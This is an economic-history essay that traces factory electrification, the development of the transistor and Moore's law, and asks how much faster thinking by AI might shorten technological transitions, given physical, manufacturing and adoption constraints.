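Electric motors spread through American factories between the 1880s and the 1920s. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) reconstructs the change from engineering journals and census data. In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned a line shaft, an iron or steel rod about three inches thick that ran the length of the ceiling. Leather belts carried the motion from the line shaft to shorter shafts and from there to the machines. The system turned all day, even when few machines were in use, and a single breakdown could stop an entire room or factory. Workers had to tighten the belts and fill the oilers, and a large plant had thousands of oilers. The machines also had to stand in rows parallel to the shaft, regardless of the order of the work.

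An electric motor probably first drove factory machinery in 1883. At first, owners replaced the steam engine with a motor and kept the shafts and belts. At a textile mill in Taftville, Connecticut, one motor drove 1,200 looms this way. The main benefit was that a distant waterfall could power the mill.

Such a replacement gained little because driving the machinery was a small part of production costs. Devine estimates that it made up less than a tenth of the total, and probably closer to a twentieth, so even free power would have cut costs by about 5%. Amdahl's law applies the same reasoning to shares of time.

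The second arrangement was group drive, in which each motor turned a short line shaft for one group of machines. The engineer H. C. Spaulding recommended it in 1891. An early example, the General Electric works at Schenectady, New York, used 43 motors to turn about a mile of shafting. Owners could shut down one department while the others ran, and build wings in any direction without carrying belts round corners. Coal use typically fell by 20% to 25%, but coal was such a small cost that the freedom to change the factory's layout mattered at least as much.

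Unit drive eliminated the shafts by giving each machine its own motor. Factories could now arrange machines in the order that work passed through them, and with no shafting overhead, they could install travelling cranes and skylights. Belts no longer slipped, so machines kept a steadier speed. In 1901 F. B. Crocker, a professor at Columbia University, reported that output often rose by 20% to 30% or more with the same floor space, machinery and workforce. His figures came from manufacturers who chose to describe their experience at engineering meetings, and disappointed owners had less reason to speak. Even half that gain, though, would have been worth more to a factory than getting its power for free.

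The electric motor made power cheaper and more convenient, but most of the benefit came from a second invention, the factory designed around the motor. Someone predicting in 1885 that motors would soon replace steam engines would also have had to foresee how buildings, lathes and cranes would change to get the economic effect right.

### The productivity surge of the 1920s

By 1929 electric motors supplied more than three quarters of the power for factory machinery. The table shows Devine's figures for the spread of motors alongside three indexes for American manufacturing, each set to 100 in 1879.

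| Year | Electric share of factory drive | Output per hour worked | Output per unit of capital | Power capacity per unit of capital |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1899 | Under 5% | 146 | 70 | 75 |
| 1909 | 25% | 167 | 59 | 76 |
| 1919 | 53% | 187 | 49 | 71 |
| 1929 | 78% | 322 | 75 | 96 |

Between 1899 and 1919 motors took over half of all factory drive, but output per hour grew by only a little over 1% a year. Over the next decade output per hour rose by 72%, and output per unit of capital rose by 52% after falling for 40 years. If cheaper power had been the main benefit, the gains should have come steadily as motors spread. Devine argues that they came late because unit drive became the most common arrangement only after the First World War.

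The economic historian Paul David made this history famous in a 1990 paper, *The Dynamo and the Computer*, which used it to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity. According to History News Network's account of his argument, New York and London had generating stations by 1881, yet an observer in 1900 would have seen little sign that electricity was making business more efficient. The surge in productivity came about 40 years after those first stations. On this view, a long wait is normal, and a lack of early gains does not show that a technology is unimportant.

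The link between unit drive and the surge is less secure than retellings usually suggest. Nobody collected full statistics on how many factories used each kind of drive. Devine inferred the date of the switch from debates in engineering journals, the slow redesign of machine tools and the growth of electricity companies. The last column of the table gives some support. Unit drive needs five to seven times as much motor capacity as group drive, because each motor has to meet its own machine's peak demand. Power capacity per unit of capital was roughly flat from 1889 to 1919 and then rose by more than a third in ten years, as it should after a switch to unit drive.

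Assembly lines also spread in the 1920s, and new limits on immigration gave employers more reason to save labour, so electricity's share of the surge remains uncertain. The year 1919 is an awkward starting point, because factories had just expanded for the war and some of the new capacity probably stood idle. Measured from 1909 instead, output per hour grew 3.3% a year up to 1929. That is still well over twice the earlier rate, so the surge does not depend on the choice of starting year.

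Later comparisons also make the 40-year wait look less like a general rule. David and Wright (1999), in *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity*, compared electrification in the United States and Britain and found both similarities and differences. Jovanovic and Rousseau (2005), in *General Purpose Technologies*, found that electricity spread more broadly than information technology and that productivity slowed more in the computer era. David, in *Computer and Dynamo*, stresses that such transitions are path-dependent, meaning they depend on earlier choices and accidents. The next such wait could therefore be much longer or shorter.

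### Whether AI would face the same delays

Jason Crawford, who writes about the history of technology, uses steam and electricity to predict a slow transition to AI in the Roots of Progress (2024) newsletter. Steam engines took more than 50 years to become common in factories and about 100 to power ships and trains, Crawford writes, and electric motors took about 50 to transform factories. Early versions of a technology need improving, they suit only some uses, and whole systems have to change to accommodate them. "My guess is the intelligence transition will take decades", Crawford concludes. When a reader objected that knowledge now spreads in hours and that AI will itself speed up innovation, someone replying on Roots of Progress, apparently Crawford, accepted that both factors are real and could make the transition faster, but still expected it to take decades.

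Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect AI's capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think the pace of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that inventing AI methods, building products from them and getting people to adopt the products happen on different timescales, so the largest effects will take decades. Electrification is a good example, since the electric motor was ready long before factories were ready to use it.

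One reply is that redesigning factories was human work, done at human speed. Engineers had to realise that the shafts were no longer needed, design new machine tools and plan new layouts. If AI can do such work much faster, the time that redesign took does not set a minimum for similar changes in the future.

The reply is strong for steam, because much of what Crawford counts as slow transition was slow invention. Newcomen's engine moved back and forth and could not turn a wheel smoothly, so the best way to run a factory with one was to pump water uphill to feed a water wheel. It also burned too much coal for most uses and was far too heavy for a vehicle. Factories, ships and railways needed better engines. How much time faster thinking would have saved depends on the obstacles already described, some of which, such as the 50 years without a separate condenser, look like shortages of ideas.

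Electrification is the harder test of whether research speed was the bottleneck, because good motors existed early. Design work still took up much of the time. By 1904, about 20 years after the first factory motor, most observers expected unit drive to replace the other systems for large tools. The machines were not ready, because builders had always designed lathes for belts and pulleys. In 1904 several of the largest makers had adapted only 30% of their range for unit drive. The engineer F. B. Duncan called that year for "a complete re-design" of machine tools, and a 1928 textbook still described only a trend towards building the motor into the tool. Faster designers could surely have shortened the delay, although some of the new tools also depended on better steel.

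Learning to use the new systems also took time, and the reply applies to part of that delay. Devine notes that unit drive did not automatically raise productivity, because somebody had to apply it intelligently. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company offered to lend motors to manufacturers and to do the engineering and installation for free. It must have thought that a lack of know-how was losing it customers. AI could supply that kind of expertise cheaply and to every firm at once. But machine operators also had to learn new routines, and people who stay in their jobs will still learn at human speed. Managers and workers also have to agree on who does what, which is closer to the organisational change that Kapoor and colleagues describe.

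Faster research would not have sped up most of the construction that electrification required. In 1909 factories generated the electricity for 64% of their motor capacity themselves. By 1919 electricity companies supplied 57%, having built large power stations and transmission lines in the meantime. Engineers had to spend time designing the stations and developing the steam turbines that made large stations economical. But even with finished designs, workers still had to pour the concrete, make the turbines and string the wire. Construction was not always the bottleneck, though, since a factory with enough money could generate its own power.

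Faster research also seems unable to shorten the wait before firms replace equipment that still works. Devine found that few manufacturers were willing to write off machinery early, and that electricity companies sold more easily to firms putting up new buildings. A shoe factory in Maine kept its line shafts until 1962.

However, Devine's own figures suggest that old equipment was not the main obstacle before 1919. The capital stock of American manufacturing, after allowing for inflation and wear, more than tripled between 1899 and 1919, so at least two thirds of the capital in use in 1919 had been added since 1899. Some of that was inventory, but much of it was buildings and machines. If good unit-drive designs had existed in 1899, owners could have put them into the new factories without scrapping anything. Not all owners could have had enough electricity and affordable motors, but the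 surge of the 1920s might still have come ten years earlier.

A rough calculation can start with the 42 years from the first factory motor in 1883 to the middle of the surge in 1925. No record shows how much of that time went to thinking, design and learning. Making them 50 times faster would have cut the 42 years to about 27 if they took three eighths of the time, or to about 11 if they took three quarters. Both figures assume that the steps came one after another, but power stations were being built while engineers redesigned machine tools. Faster design alone would therefore have saved less time wherever the power supply was the slower of the two.

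Faster research can also affect when owners replace old equipment. An owner has already paid for the old machines, so it makes sense to scrap them only when the new ones cost less in total than the old ones cost to run. Suppose the old machinery costs $100 a year to run, and new machinery would cost $85 to run plus $20 a year to pay for. The owner keeps the old machinery, because the new machinery would cost $105 a year. If a better design costs only $70 to run and the same $20 to pay for, the total falls to $90, and replacing the old machinery saves money. A technology that improves quickly should therefore displace working equipment sooner. But rapid improvement can also delay replacement, because an owner who expects a much better machine next year has a good reason not to buy one now.

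## From vacuum tubes to transistors, 1904 to 1965

Vacuum tubes and transistors both amplify weak electrical signals and switch currents on and off. Computers do arithmetic by combining large numbers of these switches. Forty-one years passed between the first amplifying tube and the first transistor, but only 11 more before engineers put a whole circuit on one piece of crystal. Laboratory notebooks give the exact dates of many of the steps, so it is easier to see what took the time than it is with steam or electricity.

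### What tubes did and why engineers wanted to replace them

John Ambrose Fleming made the first vacuum tube, the diode, in 1904. It was a glass bulb with the air pumped out and two electrodes inside. Electrons could cross from the heated electrode to the other one but not back, so current flowed in only one direction. In 1906 Lee de Forest added a metal grid between the electrodes. Today I Found Out's *Incredible Engineering* explains that the charge on the grid controls how many electrons get across, so a weak signal can control a stronger current.

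By the 1940s the telephone network depended on tubes to amplify calls and on relays (switches that an electromagnet opens and closes) to connect them. Mervin Kelly, the research director of Bell Telephone Laboratories, expected both to hold the network back. Ross's *The Foundation of the Silicon Age* reports that Kelly thought relays were too slow and that tubes burned out too soon and used too much power. Tubes also made computers large and hard to cool.

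A transistor does the work of a tube inside a crystal of a semiconductor such as germanium or silicon. Semiconductors conduct less well than metals, and traces of other elements change how they conduct. Some impurities leave spare electrons, which makes the crystal n-type. Others leave gaps called holes, which act as positive charges and make it p-type. One kind of junction transistor has a thin p-type layer between two n-type layers, and a small voltage on the middle layer controls how many electrons cross it. Physicists call these electrons minority carriers, because holes outnumber them in the middle layer. If that layer is too thick or too impure, most electrons fall into holes before they reach the other side.

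### From Lilienfeld's patent to the first transistor

Several people had the idea of a solid amplifier long before anyone built a useful one. In 1926 the physicist Julius Lilienfeld applied for an American patent on a device now called a field-effect transistor, in which an external electric field changes how well a semiconductor conducts. Laws (2013), in *Who Invented the Transistor?*, found no evidence that Lilienfeld made a working one. Potter (2025), in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, thinks the materials of the time would almost certainly have made that impossible.

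Those materials were poor partly because few people needed better ones. *The Link Between Science and Invention* (Nelson, 1962) describes how radio engineers of the 1920s turned from crystals to tubes, which they understood better and so knew how to improve. Interest in crystals revived in the 1930s, when radio research moved to higher frequencies, where tubes performed badly. During the Second World War, radar made the need for better crystals urgent, and researchers at Bell Labs and Purdue University learned to make very pure germanium and silicon and to add exact amounts of impurity.

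Germany's radar programme shows how much of such a delay can come from a lack of effort. Its commanders ignored calls for short-wavelength radar until February 1943, when a British bomber carrying a 9-centimetre set came down over Rotterdam. According to *How Europe Missed The Transistor* (Riordan, 2005), Germany then recalled more than a thousand scientists, engineers and technicians from the front and had a working prototype by summer. Having a captured set to learn from must have saved them a lot of time.

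The theory was ready before the materials. In 1931 the physicist A. H. Wilson published a quantum model of semiconductors that, in Nelson's judgement, contained most of what was needed for a fairly complete understanding. But for the next 16 years almost everyone who used it ignored minority carriers. A faster or better thinker could perhaps have worked out the junction transistor on paper in the 1930s. Nobody could have built it with the crystals available, but the design would have given somebody a reason to start purifying germanium before the war.

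In 1945 Bell Labs set up a group to study the physics of solids, with William Shockley as one of its leaders. It cost about half a million dollars a year, enough for 20 to 30 scientists, and probably fewer than half of them worked on semiconductors. Shockley had already tried and failed to build a field-effect amplifier like Lilienfeld's. By March 1946 John Bardeen had attributed the failure to electrons trapped at the surface of the crystal, which shielded its interior from the field.

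*Minority Carriers and the First Two Transistors* (Riordan and Hoddeson, 1997) uses the notebooks to trace what followed. On 17 November 1947 Walter Brattain found that a conducting liquid could overcome the shielding. On 8 December he and Bardeen switched from silicon to a kind of germanium that Purdue had developed during the war. A week later, a mistake in preparing a sample left a gold contact touching the germanium directly, and the current changed in the opposite direction from the one they expected. Bardeen concluded that holes were entering the crystal from the gold. On 16 December they put two gold contacts a fraction of a millimetre apart, and the device amplified.

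Each of these tests took days at most, so much of that month was probably spent working out what the last result meant. Events at Purdue also suggest that ideas were scarce. Early in 1947 the graduate student Ralph Bray noticed that current passed from a metal point into germanium far more easily than theory predicted. The cause was holes entering the crystal, as in the transistor, but Bray understood this only after reading Bell's paper. On the other hand, Brattain's mistake was luck, and running more experiments is a surer way to have more lucky accidents than thinking faster is.

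### From the first transistor to the integrated circuit

Shockley worked out the junction transistor by late January 1948, about five weeks after the first point-contact device. His group took until April 1950 to make one that behaved largely as his theory predicted. The main obstacle was the crystal, which had to be pure and regular, with a thin layer of the opposite conductivity type inside it. Gordon Teal and John Little learned in 1948 to pull large single crystals slowly from molten germanium. According to IEEE Spectrum's *The Lost History of the Transistor*, Teal did this research after hours with almost no support from management. More effort would probably have shortened the wait, though each crystal still took time to grow.

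Around 1950 William Pfann, also at Bell Labs, invented zone refining. A heater moves along a germanium rod, melting a narrow zone as it goes. Most impurities stay in the melt, which carries them to one end, and repeated passes can reduce them to about one part per billion. The equipment is simple, so somebody could probably have invented the method much earlier if anyone had needed germanium that pure.

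Learning to manufacture transistors took longer than inventing them. In Ross's account, the scientific phase lasted about five years and the engineering phase about eight. Workers assembled the early transistors by hand, and Nelson reports that slamming a door could change how one performed. In 1952, General Electric produced the first transistor that was easy to manufacture. The company placed many dots of indium on both sides of a thin slice of germanium, heated the slice so that the dots fused into the surface, and cut it into separate transistors.

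Germanium transistors stop working above about 75 °C, which made them unsuitable for much military equipment. Silicon tolerates more heat, but it melts at 1,415 °C and reacts with almost any container. In 1953 Henry Theuerer at Bell Labs avoided this problem by melting a zone in an upright silicon rod, where surface tension held the liquid in place without a container. Morris Tanenbaum of Bell Labs made the first silicon transistor in January 1954, and a team at Texas Instruments made another in April. Both used high-purity silicon that DuPont had only begun to supply, and Texas Instruments paid $500 a pound for it.

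In 1955 Carl Frosch and Link Derick discovered that a layer of silicon dioxide keeps certain impurities out of silicon. Engineers could etch windows in the oxide to let impurities in only where they wanted them. In late 1957 or early 1958 Jean Hoerni, at a new company called Fairchild, proposed leaving the oxide in place to protect the finished transistor. Ross writes that the good results startled specialists, who had believed that a protective layer had to grow in extremely clean conditions. Hoerni's method, called the planar process, let factories make many transistors at once on a flat surface and connect them with metal strips. In 1958 Jack Kilby at Texas Instruments built an integrated circuit, with several components in one piece of semiconductor. Robert Noyce at Fairchild soon designed another that used the planar process.

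Lilienfeld's kind of transistor took longer to develop. Bell Labs built the first successful one in 1959, after its researchers learned to grow an oxide layer that reduced how many electrons were trapped at the surface. Manufacturers started selling them in 1964 and needed about a decade in all to solve the production problems. Almost all transistors are now this type.

| Gap | Length | What mostly filled it |
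|---|---|---|
| First amplifying tube (1906) to Lilienfeld's patent (1926) | 20 years | Little demand, since tubes were new and improving |
| Lilienfeld's patent to pure wartime crystals (about 1943) | 17 years | Waiting for demand, then materials work |
| Start of the Bell project (mid-1945) to the first transistor (December 1947) | 2.5 years | Thinking and quick experiments |
| First transistor to the junction design (January 1948) | 5 weeks | Thinking |
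| Junction design to a working device (April 1950) | 2 years | Materials work |
| Working junction device to the silicon transistor (early 1954) | 4 years | Materials work, while others learned to manufacture germanium transistors |
| Silicon transistor to the planar process (about early 1958) | 4 years | Learning to manufacture |
| Planar process to Noyce's integrated circuit (early 1959) | 1 year | Thinking |

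The stages that were mainly thinking and quick experiments took about 3.6 of the 13.5 years from mid-1945 to early 1959. If those stages had been all thinking and the rest had involved none, making thought 50 times faster would have cut the total to about ten years. But crystal growers and production engineers also had to think, and if they spent half their time on it, the same speedup would have cut the total to about five years. The real share of time spent thinking is unknown, and most of the uncertainty comes from the materials and manufacturing stages.

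Lack of demand was seldom the main obstacle after 1945, although most people saw little need for transistors at first. *The New York Times* gave the invention three paragraphs at the bottom of its radio news (*The Transistor, Part 3*, 2018), and tubes still outsold transistors about two to one when Nelson wrote. But telephone companies and the armed forces needed what transistors did well and were willing to pay for it. The military would pay a large premium for reliability, which gave Texas Instruments a market for silicon transistors while they were still expensive.

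### How fast computing improved

*What Next?* (Gray, 1999) estimates how much computing a dollar bought from 1890 onward. The amount doubled every seven years between 1890 and 1960, which Gray labels the period before transistors, then every 2.3 years between 1955 and 1985, and every year after 1985. These figures suggest that the transistor made progress three times as fast.

A study covering a longer period casts doubt on this. Nordhaus (2007), in *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing*, compiled prices and speeds for 253 devices, from hand calculation to modern computers. He measured speed by the time each took to do standard tasks and adjusted costs for inflation. The rates below are continuously compounded.

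| Period | Fall in the cost of computing per year | Doubling time of computing per dollar |
|---|---|---|
| Before 1945 | 0.6% | Over 100 years |
| 1945–1955 | 45.1% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 42.5% | 1.6 years |
| 1965–1975 | 36.3% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 21.6% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 74.3% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 60.8% | 1.1 years |

Nordhaus's statistical test puts the break in the trend at 1944, though it cannot rule out neighbouring years. Bell Labs built its first transistor in 1947, and computers began using transistors between 1953 and 1956. Most of the very fast progress of 1945 to 1955 therefore came from vacuum-tube machines.

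The two series are more consistent than they look, because Gray's seven-year figure averages a long period of slow progress with a short period of very fast progress. Over the same years, 1890 to 1960, Nordhaus's rates are 0.6% a year for 55 years, 45.1% for ten and 42.5% for five. They average just under 10% a year, which also means a doubling every seven years. For 1955 to 1985, Nordhaus's average implies a doubling every 2.1 years, close to Gray's 2.3.

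The early data are weak. Nordhaus considered only 12 of the pre-1940 devices reasonably reliable, and estimates of the performance of early machines differ by up to a factor of three. A different method puts improvement before the 1940s at around 3% a year instead of 0.6%. But errors of that size could not hide a doubling every two years, so mechanical calculators did advance slowly. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, a Japanese abacus champion beat the US Army's best electric-calculator operator in Japan in four of five rounds.

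### More research or an easier technology

The break in the 1940s came from the switch to electronic computing, because electrons can change direction much faster than gears. According to Nordhaus, a typical calculating machine ran at less than one cycle a second from 1900 to 1939 and at 25,000 in the 1940s. The amplifying tube was about 40 years old by then, so tubes alone do not explain the timing. The war gave governments a reason to pay for very fast calculation, and engineers developed the idea of a computer that stores its own program. More research and a better technology arrived together, so we cannot tell from the improvement rate alone how much each contributed.

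The following decades offer a better comparison because research on semiconductors grew after 1948. Bell Labs spent more on developing the transistor than it had on discovering it, and other companies joined in. Yet the cost of computing fell no faster in 1955–1965 or 1965–1975 than in 1945–1955. The small declines in the rate over those decades are within the margin of error, but there is no sign of the increase one would expect if extra research had been the main cause of fast progress. However, tubes might not have kept up the pace of 1945–1955 for much longer, in which case the transistor prevented a slowdown.

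The transistor was unusually easy to improve, because making it smaller made it both faster and cheaper. The time electrons take to diffuse across its middle layer grows with the square of the layer's thickness. Alloy transistors, with middle layers down to about 10 micrometres thick, worked at up to about 10 million cycles a second. In 1954 Charles Lee at Bell Labs made a transistor with a middle layer about 1 micrometre thick, which reached 500 million cycles a second. Tubes also get faster when their electrodes are closer together, but workers had to assemble each tube from separate parts, while photographic methods could print many tiny transistors at once.

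Nordhaus also compares computing with electricity, which attracted a lot of engineering effort too. The price of electricity fell by 6% a year relative to wages in its first half-century, while the price of computing power fell by 47% a year in the six decades after the Second World War. Effort alone is unlikely to explain such a large difference. The nature of the technology probably explains most of the rate of improvement after 1945, while research effort had more influence on when that technology became available.

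### What simultaneous invention implies

A second team invented the transistor soon after Bell Labs. Herbert Mataré, a German radar physicist, had noticed during the war that one metal contact on germanium could affect the current through another close by, but had no time to investigate. After the war he and Heinrich Welker worked for a Westinghouse subsidiary in a house outside Paris. The effect appeared only now and then until Welker made purer germanium. In June 1948, six months after Bardeen and Brattain, they had an amplifier that worked consistently. Bell Labs was still keeping its own device secret, so Riordan concludes that Mataré and Welker could not have copied it.

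Researchers repeatedly worked on the same device independently at about the same time. Welker tried and failed to make a field-effect amplifier in March 1945, the same spring as Shockley. Two companies made silicon transistors within three months of each other, and both Kilby and Noyce patented integrated circuits in 1959. Ogburn and Thomas (1922), in *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, had listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people made independently at about the same time. They argued that an invention becomes inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor.

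Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such a list cannot show how often this happens, because its authors went looking for examples. Potter reports Clancy's tentative estimate that an invention has perhaps an 8% chance of being reinvented in the following decade. Potter examined about 190 important inventions from 1800 to 1970 and found that 105 had more than one inventor, counting people who only described the idea, like Lilienfeld, or who tried and failed. For 72 of the 190 or so, or 38%, at least two efforts succeeded or came close. Important problems attract more inventors, which probably explains much of the gap between the two estimates. Potter's figures are the better guide for the transistor because it was an important invention.

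If several teams are about to succeed, adding another should achieve little. Suppose that once pure germanium exists, two teams each need six months on average and are equally likely to succeed in any month. The first success comes after three months on average, and the second follows six months later, as the Paris transistor followed Bell's. With four teams, the first success would come after about six weeks, so doubling the number of researchers would save only six weeks. The actual saving would probably have been larger, because Bell's group needed over two years. But even saving a year would make little difference compared with the 21 years between Lilienfeld's patent and the first transistor.

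However, both pure germanium and the quantum theory that explained how it conducted came from research. Doubling the speed of every researcher from 1926 onward would have sped up the physicists and metallurgists as well as the two teams at the end. If research had filled all 21 years, the transistor would have arrived about ten years earlier. The real saving would have been smaller, because some of those years passed before anyone wanted better crystals, and faster researchers would not have made the war come sooner. Still, simultaneous invention is evidence only about adding people to the last step, and provides little evidence about speeding up the whole sequence.

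The sociologist Robert Merton wrote in *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science* that discoveries become virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. The second condition depends on research effort, and the first can too. Sufficiently pure germanium could have been available earlier if more people had worked on purifying it in the 1930s.

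Extra researchers were also more useful after the invention than just before it. General Electric found a way to manufacture transistors, Texas Instruments put silicon ones on the market and Fairchild developed the planar process, so these companies mostly added to each other's work. France had its own transistor in limited production by May 1949, but it lacked a comparable semiconductor industry and its government was more interested in nuclear power. Mataré and Welker lost support and left within a few years.

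Prerequisites also set only the earliest possible date for an invention, and sometimes nobody has the idea for decades afterwards. In an essay that (Roughly) Daily quotes, Potter gives the example of the maser, the forerunner of the laser. The historian Joan Bromberg found that the science and technology behind it had existed for decades before the physicist Charles Townes thought of combining them. Lists of simultaneous inventions tend to miss such cases, because an idea that comes 20 years late usually has only one inventor.

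## Moore's law and the growing number of chip researchers

After engineers learned to put several components on one chip, the number they could fit grew at a nearly steady rate for about half a century. People call this pattern Moore's law, after Gordon Moore. In 1965 Moore, who ran research at Fairchild, observed that the number of components on the most economical chip was doubling about once a year. The Computer History Museum's *1965* reports that he projected 65,000 components per chip by 1975, which is ten doublings from about 64. In 1975 Moore, by then at Intel, noted that the industry had kept up with this projection but slowed his forecast to a doubling every two years.

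The modern version of Moore's law refers to the number of transistors on a processor and keeps the two-year doubling time. This is growth of 41% a year, or 35% a year compounded continuously. Many writers instead give the doubling time as 18 months, but that figure originally described chip performance, which rose faster than the transistor count because smaller transistors also switched faster.

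Over the same period, chip companies increased their research effort many times over. No other technology combines such a long record of steady progress with such a large rise in effort, so chips are a good case for studying what extra researchers achieved and whether faster ones would have achieved more.

### How companies make a new generation of chips

The two years in Moore's law are the time between chip generations, but each generation takes longer than that to develop. The durations below are rough figures for advanced chips in recent decades.

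| Step | Rough duration | What takes the time |
|---|---|---|
| Developing the manufacturing process | 3 to 5 years | Thought, and repeated trials on silicon wafers |
| Designing the chip | 2 to 4 years | Mostly thought, with help from computers |
| Verifying the design | 1 to 2 years, overlapping with design | Thought and computer simulation |
| Building and equipping a factory | 2 to 3 years | Construction and installing machines |
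| Processing a wafer | 2 to 4 months | Hundreds of physical and chemical steps |

Chip design and verification are mostly thinking and computing. Designers decide what the chip will do and how to arrange its transistors. Verification engineers then simulate the design to find mistakes, because correcting a mistake in finished silicon means making new wafers, which takes months.

Moore's law depends mainly on process engineers, who work out how to make smaller transistors reliably. Many chips are made together on a wafer, a thin disc of silicon. Machines coat the wafer with a layer of material, print a pattern on it with light, etch the pattern and add impurities, then repeat the cycle dozens of times. An engineer who wants to know how a change affects a finished chip has to wait for a wafer to go through every step. If that takes three months, engineers can run only eight rounds of trials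 in two years when each round builds on the last.

Engineers can learn faster by running many wafers with different settings at once and by testing short sequences of steps separately. Wafers also spend much of their time queuing for machines, so a company willing to leave expensive machines idle can get results sooner. Faster thinkers would analyse each round of results more quickly and might choose better trials, but they could not make a layer of material grow faster.

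New generations of chips arrived every two years because companies worked on several at once. While one factory made the current chips, other teams were already developing the next two generations. The two-year interval therefore depended both on how long it took to complete the steps that had to be done in order and on how many teams and factories a company could afford.

### An 18-fold rise in research effort

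*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) measured how much research it took to keep Moore's law going. It defined research productivity as the rate of improvement divided by the research effort behind it. If research productivity is constant, the same research effort should produce the same percentage improvement every year.

In the working-paper version, Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017) collected research spending from 30 semiconductor companies and 11 makers of chip-manufacturing equipment. For companies that also made other things, such as IBM and Samsung, they estimated the semiconductor part of the spending from the share of patents that concerned semiconductors. They then divided the total by the average income of American men with a university degree to get the number of researchers the money could have hired.

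Research effort rose 18-fold between 1971 and 2014. Bloom and colleagues assumed that the number of transistors per chip grew at a constant 35% a year, which implies that research productivity fell by a factor of 18. It fell 6.8% a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed constant, 18 times the effort would have shortened the doubling time from two years to about 40 days.

Research productivity has fallen outside the chip industry too. For the American economy as a whole, Bloom and colleagues found that research effort had risen 23-fold since the 1930s while economic productivity growth slowed a little, so research productivity fell by a factor of 41. It also fell for most of the crops and medical treatments they studied.

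### A model of research effort and progress

Economists usually describe this relationship with a model that Charles Jones, one of the paper's authors, introduced in 1995. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, explain it and review ways to fit it to data. Written for chips, it is:

dA/dt = θ × R^λ × A^(1−β)

- **A** is the level of the technology, here the number of transistors per chip, and dA/dt is how much A increases per year.
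- **R** is research effort.
- **λ** (lambda) measures how much is gained by doing more research at the same time. If λ is 1, doubling the effort doubles progress. If λ is 0.5, doubling the effort gives only 41% more progress, because researchers duplicate each other's work or the additional ones are less able.
- **β** (beta) measures how much harder improvement becomes as the technology advances. If β is 0, a fixed amount of effort always produces the same percentage improvement. If β is 1, it always adds the same number of transistors.
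- **θ** (theta) is a constant that converts effort into progress.

Dividing both sides by A gives the improvement rate, θ × R^λ × A^(−β). For this rate to stay constant, R^λ has to grow as fast as A^β, so λ times the growth rate of effort must equal β times the growth rate of the technology. Effort grew 6.8% a year and transistor counts grew 35%, so β is about 0.2 times λ. Bloom and colleagues assume λ is 1, which makes β about 0.2 for chips, compared with 3.4 for the whole economy.

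Each doubling of chip performance made further improvement harder by an unusually small amount, but research productivity still fell quickly because transistor counts doubled more than 21 times in 43 years. Bloom and colleagues suggest that companies put up with the decline because chips have so many uses that demand for better ones kept growing.

The model also suggests that if companies had kept research at its 1971 level, with β at 0.2, transistor counts would have risen about 1,000-fold by 2014, instead of more than 3 million-fold. The improvement rate would have dropped from 35% to about 9% a year. If λ is 0.5, and β therefore 0.1, the rise would have been about 10,000-fold. On either assumption, most of the improvement depended on the growth in research effort.

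This calculation assumes that effort matters, but the steady growth of transistor counts cannot prove that it does. A model in which both λ and β are zero, so that chips improve by 35% a year regardless of spending, fits the same record perfectly. Erdil and colleagues report that for many technologies, no available measure of effort explains the pace of progress significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect.

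Companies' continued spending on research is better evidence that effort mattered. They treated Moore's law as a target, and Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to stay on schedule. If so, progress stayed steady even though some steps were harder than others, because companies spent more on the harder ones. They probably would not have increased their research 18-fold if they could have met the same target with the old budget. However, some of the extra spending may have gone toward beating rivals rather than advancing the whole industry, so the increase doesn't show how much effort mattered.

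### More researchers and faster researchers

Forecasting what a sudden increase in research effort would do requires a value for λ, but we can estimate only the ratio of β to λ from the steady progress of chips. *Economic impacts of AI-augmented R&D* (2022) lists published estimates of λ from studies of patents and national economies, which range from 0.10 to 0.85, with most below 0.5. None of them is specifically about chips, but they suggest that λ could be well below the value of 1 that Bloom and colleagues use.

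| λ | Immediate increase in progress from 50 times the research effort |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50-fold |
| 0.5 | 7-fold |
| 0.2 | 2.2-fold |

Bloom and colleagues point out that λ may be lower for a sudden increase than for a gradual one. If companies doubled their research in a single year, they would have to hire less able people, and many researchers would work on the same problems. Over 43 years, they had time to train new engineers and divide up the work. The historical record may therefore make a sudden increase look more effective than it would be.

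None of these estimates applies directly to faster researchers. λ falls below 1 because people working at the same time can't use results their colleagues don't have yet. One engineer who thinks 50 times faster finishes each piece of work before starting the next, so has no reason to repeat it. Yudkowsky makes a similar argument from computing, where a fast processor can do the work of several slow ones by taking their tasks in turn, but the reverse isn't always possible.

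If researchers, laboratories and factories all worked 50 times faster, the same progress in chips would take a fiftieth of the calendar time, whatever the value of λ. If engineers thought faster but nothing else sped up, wafers would still take months to make, and Amdahl's law would limit the gain. Speeding up researchers could therefore achieve either more or less than multiplying their number by the same factor, depending on how much of the work on each chip generation is physical.

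### Problems with counting research effort

The figure of 18 depends heavily on whose research counts. A January 2017 draft of the same paper put the rise at 75-fold. The later working paper gives several alternatives:

| Research counted | Rise in effort, 1971–2014 |
|---|---|
| Only the share of each company's spending that matches its semiconductor patents | 8-fold |
| The same, with less weight on conglomerates and memory-chip makers | 11-fold |
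| Main estimate | 18-fold |
| All spending by semiconductor companies, with less weight on conglomerates and memory-chip makers | 26-fold |
| Intel only | 347-fold |
| Intel and AMD | 352-fold |

The figures for Intel are so high because Intel was three years old in 1971 and did only 0.4% of the industry's research. Erdil and colleagues warn that narrow measures of effort often grow much faster than broad ones, since new companies and new fields start from almost nothing. An industry-wide total avoids most of this distortion, but it may include research that had little to do with putting more transistors on a chip. Even at Intel, only 8% of patents were for semiconductors by 2010.

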